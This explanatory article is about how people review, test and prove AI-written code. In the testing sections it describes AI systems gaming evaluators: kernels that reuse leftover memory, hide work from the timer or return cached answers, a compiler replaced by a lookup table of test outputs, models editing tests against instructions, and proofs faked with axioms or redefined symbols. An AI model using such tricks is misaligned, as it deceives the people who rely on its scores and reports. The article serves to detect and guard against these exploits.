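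Fourteen students commented on the style of the code, which Zi and colleagues considered normal, concise Python. The code used shortcuts that the course had not taught. The study included no human-written functions, so it doesn't show that AI-written code is harder for beginners than other professional-looking code.

### When nobody can explain the change

A reviewer who doesn't understand a change would normally ask the author. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the author may now reply that the AI did it that way and they left it. Another developer tried to coach an AI agent through review comments, while the human author only passed messages along. When an author doesn't understand their own change, the reviewer may be the first person who has to understand it.

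The survey results on explanation are mixed, however. Nearly half of the respondents said that authors now failed more often to explain or justify their changes. But far more respondents said that descriptions lacking context had become rarer than said they had become more common. An AI system can describe a change in seconds, so more pull requests probably have a proper description. Several interviewees complained that these descriptions often left out the reason for the change. The survey found no significant increase in changes that lacked the reasoning a reviewer needed, so this problem may mainly affect the senior reviewers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed.

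A reviewer who knows that a colleague is careful with databases but tends to rush error handling can check the error handling more closely. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that reviewers lack this knowledge when a language model writes the code, and that the model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. Reviewers then can't tell which lines need the most attention. One of the developers in the study by Newman and colleagues now reads every change as if an intern had written it.

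JetBrains based its framework on work with 17 practitioners and a survey. The underlying paper, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), reports that 54 of the 97 survey responses appeared to come from language models, which left 43. This evidence is enough to describe the problem but not to measure how common it is.

AI systems can also build a track record, though it works differently from a colleague's. Meta, for example, keeps 60 days of history for each type of task it gives one of its AI tools, including how often people reject or undo the resulting changes. A reviewer can learn from this history which kinds of change tend to go wrong, but not which line of the current change is doubtful.

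### Do reviewers miss more defects in AI-written code?

An experiment could directly test whether reviewers find defects as reliably in AI-written code as in human-written code by giving professional programmers unlabeled samples of both, with known defects, and counting how many they find in each. Few if any published experiments do this. The closest ones test how people react to a label saying whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

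*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read code that people had written before October 2021. The researchers added faults and attributed some sections to a fictional AI tool. Reviewers examined those sections as closely as the rest but spent more time on them. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants saw each author's name, photo and role before reviewing four short changes. The author's seniority affected their reviews, but a statement that the author had used AI did not. These experiments suggest that reviewers don't become careless when they hear that AI was involved, but they can't show whether AI's mistakes are harder to spot.

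A proper experiment would be difficult. Researchers could not insert the same faults into both kinds of code, because the question is whether AI's own mistakes are harder to spot than people's. They would need naturally occurring defects and a reliable list of them. If reviewers find 60% of the defects in human code and 50% of those in AI code, the experiment would need nearly 400 independent attempts to find a defect for each kind of code to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experienced reviewers may not be hard to find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and nearly half had already reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

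Without such experiments, the best evidence is reviewers' reports, which can include only the defects that someone eventually noticed. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to an email product that solved the original problem but would have broken the way people view their mail about 99% of the time. The team realized this only after merging the fix.

### Does reviewing take more understanding than writing?

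Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that checking an AI-written change takes more understanding than making a change by hand. Someone who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to understand it, or the change will probably fail. But a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that already passes its automated tests without understanding it, and never find out that they didn't. The reviewer therefore has to understand the code and also judge correctly whether they have understood it.

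People often misjudge their own understanding. Spinellis cites research in which people thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. He adds that language models write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In response to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit benefits if people worry about this, and plenty of reviewers probably don't understand every detail of their colleagues' code either. But if Spinellis is right, some of the confident 26% are mistaken.

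Part of his argument applies to all code review, because a reviewer can also approve human-written code that they don't understand. But a human author usually had to understand the change to make it work, while it's possible that nobody has ever understood an AI-written change. Reviewers can test their understanding with little effort by choosing an input, predicting the output and then running the code. The beginners found this task very difficult, but a professional who gets it wrong at least learns that they need to read the code again.

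Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, thinks AI has mostly made old problems bigger. He cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, whose main difficulties were already slow feedback, large changes and finding out why someone had made a change. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description. He recommends what researchers have long advised, such as keeping changes small, explaining them and setting aside time for review. Woodruff similarly suggests generating less code and limiting the size of each change.

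Developers' own preferences fit this advice fairly well. When Newman and colleagues asked which measures had helped most, 27% put having authors review their own code before submission among their top two, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intentions. Only 11% chose blocking changes that were too large, but people could pick only measures they had used or seen, and just 18% had seen this one, so it was popular where teams had tried it. Nobody measured whether any of these steps helped reviewers find more defects.

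Splitting a 2,000-line feature into ten changes makes each review easier, but reviewers still have to read all 2,000 lines, and a reviewer who sees one change at a time may miss how the changes interact. Reviewers may also lack the time to read it all. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week. The median participant in the survey by Newman and colleagues already spent 6 to 10 hours.

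A good explanation can make up for an absent author if whoever submits the change understands it. But neither explanations nor smaller changes help much when the method is unfamiliar. Nobody can usefully divide a four-instruction sign function into smaller changes, and even its inventor's explanation was slightly wrong. For everyday AI-written code, which is mostly conventional, Houck is probably right that good habits would solve much of the problem. Spinellis's warning is more serious for programs that a search selected for their scores, because there may never have been an explanation to pass on.

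### What a reader can notice that other checks can't

Tests and proofs check a program against its specification, but a reader can also ask whether the specification is what anyone wanted. In the courier example, perfect tests and a mathematical proof would both show that sort3 works, but customers would still see the wrong prices. Reviewers already seem to be focusing more on this kind of question. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% agreed that they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Some of that extra effort is probably needed only because the purpose of AI-written changes is often unclear.

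Reading can also reveal code that nobody needs. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that language models tend to add things a project will never use. He often asks the author whether they meant to include something, and often they did not. The extra code may work and pass every test, but someone will have to maintain it. A second copy of an existing function is worse, because a programmer may later fix a bug in one copy and not know about the other. Although automatic tools can find identical copies and code that nothing calls, they can't determine whether a working feature will be useful, because that depends on what people plan to do.

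Design problems are harder to see because they often cause no failure at the time. The courier code names each courier separately, so it works until the shop adds a fourth, and then someone has to change every place that lists them. Of the respondents who compared reviewing now with the past, 44% said that the people who write the code discuss design with them in advance less than they used to, while 20% disagreed. The review may therefore be the first time that a second person considers the design. But only 18% of the people in the LeadDev survey said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of a system.

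Reviewers can make these judgments even when they can't follow the code in detail. If a kernel is incomprehensible, for example, they can still ask whether the program needs it, whether the surrounding code gives it the right kind of data, and whether a slower version that people understand would be fast enough. But they can't tell by reading the kernel whether it always computes the right answer.

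## Testing, and programs that pass tests for the wrong reason

Testing works as well on an incomprehensible kernel as on a clear one, because people only have to run the program and check its output. It therefore matters more when a search produces strange code that nobody can verify by reading. But the same search also makes tests less reliable, because it finds evaluator exploits, which are programs that score well through an unnoticed flaw in the evaluator.

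Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits such a flaw. Someone who writes five versions of a kernel by hand has a 0.5% chance of running into it, but a search through 5,000 candidates has a 99.3% chance. A single exploit can spoil the result, because exploits often get the best scores. For example, a kernel that skips the arithmetic finishes almost immediately.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

This happened publicly in February 2025 to Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Its AI CUDA Engineer wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a library for building AI models, into kernels. The system compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's, discarded the kernels that gave wrong answers, and used the rest as examples for writing faster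 ones.

The 250 tasks came from the KernelBench benchmark. Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own code on 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. On a few, the kernels seemed at least 50 times as fast. The announcement, which the newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes, emphasized speedups of 10 to 100 times.

Outsiders then examined the kernels and could not confirm the claims. One Twitter user noticed that some kernels avoided the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluator used memory. By February 24, four days after the report's date, Sakana had admitted this in a statement, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

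*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, lists a memory exploit of this kind. The evaluator runs the trusted PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in the graphics processor's memory. The software later frees that memory, usually without erasing it. When the new kernel allocates space for its output, it can get the same region. A kernel that does nothing then appears to have produced the correct answer in almost no time.

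Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the real improvement would probably be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That means kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast, not 10 to 100 times. The median that Sakana first reported falls within the corrected range. This doesn't prove that the median was right, but it fits the expectation that exploits are most common among the highest scores, which made the headline.

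### Correct kernels with misleading scores

Several of the same researchers later examined the benchmark, KernelBench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times.

They give two kernels as examples of cheating, but neither depends on fooling the correctness check. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one and was 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix by one number. The PyTorch version treated it like any other matrix, so with 1,000 rows it did 1,000 multiplications for every entry in the answer, 999 of them by zero. The kernel's method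 is sound, and most programmers would think of it, but it was compared with a very inefficient baseline.

The printed code also contains a bug. When the number of columns isn't a multiple of 128, some threads (parallel copies of the program) write zeros past the end of their row and into the next one, which can overwrite correct answers. KernelBench tested each task at only one size, so the kernel could pass despite the bug.

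The other kernel was 124 times as fast as PyTorch on a task that includes softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list contained a single number, so softmax always gave 1. The later steps used only that 1 and a fixed scaling factor, so the final output was the same for every input. The kernel returned that constant. No test of its output could fairly reject it, because the output is correct. The fault is in the specification, which describes a long calculation that has no effect on the output.

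### How often models exploit their tests

In *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia researchers had an AI system optimize 235 kernel tasks, and their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions as exploits. Some flags may be wrong, because another language model made some of the judgments, and the figure excludes undetected exploits.

Many of the exploits made a kernel appear faster than it was. A graphics processor can work through several queues of operations, called streams. If the evaluator times only one stream, a kernel can put its work in another. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that found this trick during reinforcement learning and got a reported 18-fold speedup, although the calculation was no faster than before. Other kernels did the work once, while the evaluator was checking the answer, and returned the stored result during timing. Some replaced the function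 that reads the clock.

A few submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as ordinary text, so a person or program reviewing the source code would not see what the kernel did. *Kevin* (2025), a paper about a model trained to write kernels, mentions a simpler trick, which is to copy the existing PyTorch version.

Tests can miss more in a larger program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from reading a simple data format to writing an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the difference was 43 to 48 percentage points.

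In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

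Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores "reward hacking", but that label seems too broad because they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns from another table. The visible tests were too simple to reveal this ordinary bug.

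Adding visible tests that combined features helped in some cases. It reduced the difference for the database task from 35 points to 9, but the difference for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Better tests apparently help most when the agent can write the right program and only lacks a reason to.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) identified exploits much less ambiguously by changing the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The instructions told the models to follow the description and to stop if a test contradicted it, so any program that passed violated the specification.

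On the versions of these impossible tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real problems in public software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when one test value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong test value, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code with a special case, such as returning "not prime" for 7, or code that returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything. When two tests required different outputs for the same input, a program could count its calls and change its output on the second one.

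On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 exploited 92% of the tasks when the instructions were loosely worded and 1% when they were strictly worded. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving the model the option to stop and flag the problem for a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9%.

The percentages come from 2025 models on tests they could pass only by doing something wrong, so they don't predict how often current models exploit tests in everyday work. But they show that a model can identify what the specification requires and still write code that violates it to pass.

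### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

A program can also pass its tests without any exploit and still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organization METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests.

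That estimate allows for disagreement between reviewers. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. On a scale where the human changes score 100%, the AI systems' approval rate from maintainers was about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the tests. The maintainers rejected changes for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the original problem.

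The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. For these reasons, METR doesn't conclude that AI systems can't write acceptable changes. The comparison still shows that the tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted.

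Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests for one particular change, and that these can be too strict for other valid solutions. A test might require the exact wording of an error message. Unexpected programs are at risk because a test based on the usual approach may reject a correct program that works differently. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample, where only one of 27 issues had tests that rejected a change the maintainers would have accepted.

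### What 10,000 passes can show

Suppose the evaluator has no flaws and a program passes *n* tests on randomly chosen inputs. If the program fails on a proportion *p* of such inputs, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

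If a program passes *n* tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 10,000 passes, the limit is 0.03%, so a program used a million times a day could still give up to 300 wrong answers daily. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take about three billion passes.

The limit applies only if the inputs in real use come from the same distribution as those in the tests. For example, a function that sorts three numbers might fail only when two of them are equal. If the tests use random 32-bit numbers, the chance that 10,000 tests include such a case is about 1 in 140,000. But the function might have to sort prices at an online shop, where equal prices are common. An attacker could also make it fail every time by choosing equal numbers, however rarely it fails on random inputs.

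The calculation also assumes that the tests played no part in choosing the program. Suppose a search tries a million programs that each fail on one input in 1,000. Each has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of passing 10,000 random tests, so about 45 should pass. All 45 have a failure rate of 0.1%, more than three times the 0.03% limit. Finishing the search first and then testing the chosen program on new random inputs avoids this problem. If that program fails and the search resumes, the next candidate needs new inputs too.

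### Which tests catch which exploits

Random testing is only one of several methods, and each can catch exploits that another would miss.

| Method | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive testing | A special case for the number 7 | An answer that changes on the second call |
| Fuzzing | A kernel that writes outside its own memory | A wrong answer that causes no crash |
| Comparison with a slow, trusted version | A table of stored answers, if the inputs are new | An answer copied from the trusted version |
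| Checking known relations | A leftover answer from an earlier input | A wrong answer that fits the relation |
| Hidden tests | A program written to fit the visible tests | Work hidden from the clock |

Exhaustive testing runs a program on every possible input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, so a computer that checks a billion per second needs a few seconds. Those inputs include the most negative number, which Massalin's tests of the sign function left out. For a function of two 32-bit numbers, the same computer would need 585 years, unless a small set of patterns covers every input, as it did for AlphaDev's sorting routines. Exhaustive testing also assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Restarting the program for each input prevents it from counting calls and changing its output based on the count.

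Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs, often made by randomly changing valid ones. Many fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, then further change the inputs that reached new parts. A fuzzer can find faults without having correct outputs to compare against, because a crash or a forbidden memory access is a fault under almost any specification. A fuzzer that varied the matrix sizes and checked for forbidden memory accesses would probably find the bug in the diagonal matrix kernel quickly. Fuzzing still leaves most inputs untried, so it can miss bugs that a proof would reveal.

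A slow, trusted version of a program can supply the right answer for any input. KernelBench already compared kernels with such a version, but its evaluator let kernels reuse the trusted version's answer. Running the new kernel first, or filling its output space with meaningless numbers beforehand, prevents this. The comparison also has to allow for rounding errors, which creates another weakness. If the evaluator accepts differences of up to 0.01 and every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a program that always returns zero will pass. Lange and colleagues excluded tasks with such small outputs from their stricter analysis.

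When no trusted version of a program exists to compare against, or running one would take too long, testers can check known relations between the program's outputs on different inputs. For example, shuffling a list shouldn't change the sorted result, and doubling one of two matrices should double their product. A program that returns an old answer usually fails the second check, but one that always returns zeros passes it.

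Matrix multiplication has a much stronger relation, which Rūsiņš Freivalds used in the 1970s. His test checks whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B* by choosing a random list *x* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. For *n*×*n* matrices this takes about 3*n*^2 multiplications, compared with *n*^3 to calculate the product in the ordinary way. If *C* is wrong, at least one row of *C* − *AB* contains a nonzero number. Whatever the other entries of *x* are, at most one of the two choices for the entry that multiplies this number can make the row's product with *x* zero. A wrong answer therefore passes at most half the time, and the chance that it passes with 20 independent lists is less than one in a million.

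Unlike the 3/*n* limit, this guarantee covers one particular answer, so it holds even if the input is rare or was chosen to cause a failure. A company could use a kernel that no one can understand and check every result this way. Rounding complicates the comparison in practice, and most programs have no relation this powerful.

Hiding the tests prevents an author from fitting a program to them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in their impossible tasks, the rate of successful exploits fell to nearly zero. The models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Hidden tests lose their value if developers keep using the results to choose between versions, because this selects for programs that fit those tests too. They also don't help when the visible and hidden tests share a flaw, such as a clock that measures only one stream.

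### Telling a discovery from an exploit

A real discovery and an exploit can look alike at first, since both may have an extraordinary score and code that nobody can follow. One useful check is to calculate the least time the hardware would need for the task. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 processor. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the two can overlap, so the minimum for the whole task is 0.138 milliseconds.

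A time below the limit is a strong reason to suspect an exploit, but it isn't proof, because the limit assumes a particular method. If one of the matrices is diagonal, a correct kernel only has to read the other matrix, scale its rows and write the result, which could take about 0.02 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits don't account for savings that depend on the data's values. When a time looks impossible, they examine both the kernel and the limit.

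Changing the evaluator while keeping the task the same also helps. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs kernels inside complete AI software and measures the time from a separate process, which the kernel can't alter. If a kernel returns old or unfinished results, the AI model's answers soon get worse, even if those results would have passed a test of the kernel alone.

Results on other benchmarks can serve the same purpose. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that a model at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% on one coding benchmark over a weekend, but not on others. The test environments turned out to contain each project's history of changes, where the model could presumably look up solutions.

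A legitimate speedup can also disappear on different inputs. *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?*, on John D. Cook's blog, reports that matrix multiplication on a graphics processor can run at half its top speed or less when the matrix size changes slightly. A kernel may be an improvement for one size and useless for the next. Wrong answers at a new size are more serious than lost speed.

Another easy check is to delete the main calculation and run the tests again. If the program still passes, either the evaluator isn't checking the calculation or the task doesn't need it. The kernel that reused old memory and the one that returned a constant would both pass, so a reviewer could discount their high scores without having to understand the rest of the code.

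Reviewers can also look for operations that seem unrelated to the task, such as reading the clock, opening test files, counting calls or storing earlier answers. Some of these have legitimate uses. Lin and colleagues banned multiple streams from their benchmark, accepting that this would exclude some valid optimizations. Scaling Intelligence Lab still recommends inspecting every high-scoring kernel by hand, because new exploits keep appearing after its developers fix the known ones.

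The most convincing evidence for a discovery is a testable explanation of the improvement. The diagonal matrix kernel supposedly saves time by skipping multiplications by zero. If so, a short PyTorch program that only scales the rows should also be far faster than the original PyTorch version. The kernel's own contribution is its speedup over that short program, which may be much less than a factor of 51.

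## Proving that code is correct

A mathematical proof also covers the inputs that no test tried, and people can rely on it without understanding how the program works.

### A strange way to calculate an average

Suppose an image program stores the brightness of each pixel as an 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, and has to find the average of two of them, rounded down. The obvious formula is (*a* + *b*)/2. If every intermediate result also has to fit in 8 bits, this formula gives 22 for 200 and 100 instead of 150. The sum, 300, doesn't fit, so the processor drops 256 and keeps 44, which is then halved. The formula fails whenever the sum is 256 or more, which happens for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs, but tests that use only small numbers won't reveal the error.

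A program search might return this instead:

```
(a AND b) + ((a XOR b) shifted right by one)
```

AND compares the binary digits of *a* and *b* column by column and gives 1 where both are 1. XOR, or exclusive-or, gives 1 where exactly one is 1. Shifting right by one drops the last digit, which halves the number and rounds it down.

| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 11001000 | 200 |
| *b* | 01100100 | 100 |
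| *a* AND *b* | 01000000 | 64 |
| *a* XOR *b* | 10101100 | 172 |
| *a* XOR *b*, shifted | 01010110 | 86 |

The result is 64 + 86 = 150, which is correct. The reason is an identity that holds for all whole numbers:

*a* + *b* = 2(*a* AND *b*) + (*a* XOR *b*)

The proof considers one column at a time. Two 0s add up to 0, and both AND and XOR give 0. A 0 and a 1 add up to 1, and XOR gives that 1. Two 1s add up to 2, and AND gives 1, which the identity doubles. Both sides therefore agree in every column, so they are equal. Halving both sides gives (*a* AND *b*) + (*a* XOR *b*)/2. The first term is a whole number, so only the second needs rounding, which the shift does. The final addition can't overflow, because its result is the average, which is never more than 255.

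You don't have to follow this argument to trust the formula. A computer can try all 65,536 pairs in a fraction of a second and compare each answer with the true average, which is as conclusive as the algebra. Someone who knows what an average is could approve the function on this basis without knowing what XOR is.

The argument also works for 32-bit numbers, but the exhaustive check doesn't, since it would take centuries.

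### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking means showing that two programs give the same output on every permitted input. A solver can often settle whether they do without trying every input. Usually one program is slow but obviously correct, such as one that computes an average using an extra digit for the sum, and the other is fast but unusual.

The solver looks for an input on which the two programs differ. It treats each binary digit of *a* and *b* as a variable that can be true or false, and translates each instruction into logical conditions that link those variables. It then adds the condition that the two outputs differ in at least one digit. For the obvious formula, the solver might find that 200 and 100 satisfy all the conditions, which exposes the bug. For the strange formula, it finds that no values satisfy them, so the two programs always agree.

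This is the same kind of problem as 3-SAT, and the worst cases can take an impractical amount of time. Solvers do much better on most real programs. When some choices lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies the few responsible and never tries that combination again, which can rule out billions of inputs in one step. Solvers are fast and predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day to check who has access to stored data, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Programs that multiply large numbers are much harder for solvers.

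A solver is a large program, and a bug could make it miss a difference. Many solvers can therefore write out a proof of their answer that a much smaller program can check.

### Loops and invariants

A loop can run any number of times, so a solver can't write out all its steps as conditions. The usual way around this is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. This function multiplies two whole numbers, neither of them negative, in an unfamiliar way:

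```
def multiply(a, b):
    x, y, total = a, b, 0
    while y > 0:
        if y % 2 == 1: total = total + x
        x, y = 2 * x, y // 2
    return total
```

In each round it adds *x* to the total if *y* is odd, then doubles *x* and halves *y*, rounding down. The invariant is that total + *xy* always equals *ab*. For 13 × 11, the values are:

| After round | *x* | *y* | total | total + *xy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
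| 0 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 143 |
| 1 | 26 | 5 | 13 | 143 |
| 2 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 143 |
| 3 | 104 | 1 | 39 | 143 |
| 4 | 208 | 0 | 143 | 143 |

If *y* is even, doubling *x* and halving *y* leaves *xy* unchanged. If *y* is odd, rounding down makes the new *xy* smaller by *x*, but the total grows by the same amount. When the loop ends, *y* is 0, so the total must be *ab*. The loop does end, because *y* gets smaller every round and can't go below 0.

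Each of these steps concerns a single round, so a solver can usually check it. Finding the invariant is the hard part. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, often needs its users to supply invariants, and most programmers have never learned how. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest invariants. A bad suggestion only wastes some time, because the verifier rejects any invariant that doesn't hold.

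### Why an untrusted author can write the proof

For larger programs, people use proof systems such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which can express almost any mathematical statement. In Lean, the claim that the strange average is correct looks like this:

```
theorem average_correct (a b : BitVec 8) :
    ((a &&& b) + ((a ^^^ b) >>> 1)).toNat
      = (a.toNat + b.toNat) / 2
```

The first line declares *a* and *b* to be any 8-bit numbers. The symbols `&&&`, `^^^` and `>>>` stand for AND, XOR and a right shift, and `toNat` converts an 8-bit number into an ordinary whole number, which can't overflow. The proof comes after this statement and may be one line or a million. Lean's core, a proof checker, accepts or rejects it.

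A person who relies on the theorem has to understand the statement but can skip the proof. Kleppmann (2025) therefore argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. In code review, by contrast, the reviewer has to verify the model's explanation, however fluent, as well as its code.

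An author who wanted to deceive people would do better to redefine a symbol, so that the theorem looks right but means something else, or to add an axiom, an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. Lean's reference manual explains that a check mark beside a theorem means only that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in that file and the libraries it imports.

Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and unaligned AI. Someone writes the statement to be proved in a trusted environment, with a placeholder for the proof. The tool then checks the submitted proof against this original statement, so whoever submits the proof can't substitute an easier statement unnoticed.

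### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs of this kind used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source software through entry points, small programs that pass a string of bytes to a library, for example as if it were an image file. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into a claim that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the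 code). Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the core of Rocq checked them.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try almost none of them. The proofs cover every input, but they are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, including about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need nearly 500 years to read everything.

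Trying to prove that a program never crashes also exposes the cases in which it does, because the proof fails in those cases. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory). Fuzzers had already been running on these libraries, so this is strong evidence that proofs can find bugs that extensive testing misses.

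The no-crash property is weak, however. An image library that drew every picture upside down would satisfy it unless an assertion checked the result. Anthropic also tried to prove stronger properties of a few programs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression method zlib meets its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team checked that description by comparing the interpreter with CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The two agreed on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were all known edge cases.

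The 239 proofs describe single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running on a simplified model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover errors that occur when several threads run at once, when a program loads shared libraries as it starts, or when the hardware misbehaves. Most phones and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the same source. The results are therefore good evidence about the libraries' source code, but they don't prove that the versions most people run are safe. Where Claude fixed a bug before the proof, the proof applies only to the fixed version.

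Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the trusted components that were not already public. It has invited others to verify the work.

### Twenty person-years for one small system

seL4, the core of an operating system, is the standard example of how much work proofs used to take. The table uses Kleppmann's figures for it.

| | seL4, 2009 | Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 |
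|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 239 compiled test programs |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 180 million lines |
| Main author of the proof | people | Claude |
| Time | 20 person-years | a few weeks |
| What the proof establishes | the system does what its specification requires | the programs don't crash |

seL4 took half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. The newer project produced 900 times as much proof in far less time, but the last row makes this an uneven comparison. Showing that a program never crashes is much easier than showing that it always does the right thing. A few weeks on the calendar is also a different measure from 20 person-years of labour, and length is a poor measure of a proof's value, since a clumsy proof is longer than an elegant one.

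Paraskevopoulou offers a closer comparison, between a proof by human experts and a similar one by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proof shows that one step of CertiRocq, a compiler whose developers are proving it correct, preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates. The experts took several months to write their proof, which has 4,200 lines. The model wrote its proof, which covers a different step and has about 6,000 lines, in 94.5 hours. A person guided the model but wrote none of the proof. The model used the experts' proof as a template, so they had already done some of the hardest thinking. Even so, it took much less time, and the two proofs are about equally strong.

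### Wrong, weak and empty specifications

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it is only as useful as that specification. Suppose someone leaves out `toNat` on the right-hand side of the statement about averages. The addition there then becomes 8-bit addition, which overflows, so the specification requires the average of 200 and 100 to be 22. The buggy formula meets this specification, and a checker would accept a proof that it does.

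A specification can also be too weak. If it only requires the result to lie between *a* and *b*, a function that always returns *a* meets it. The worst case is a vacuous specification, whose conditions no input can satisfy. For example, every program meets a specification that applies only to 8-bit numbers greater than 255, because no such numbers exist.

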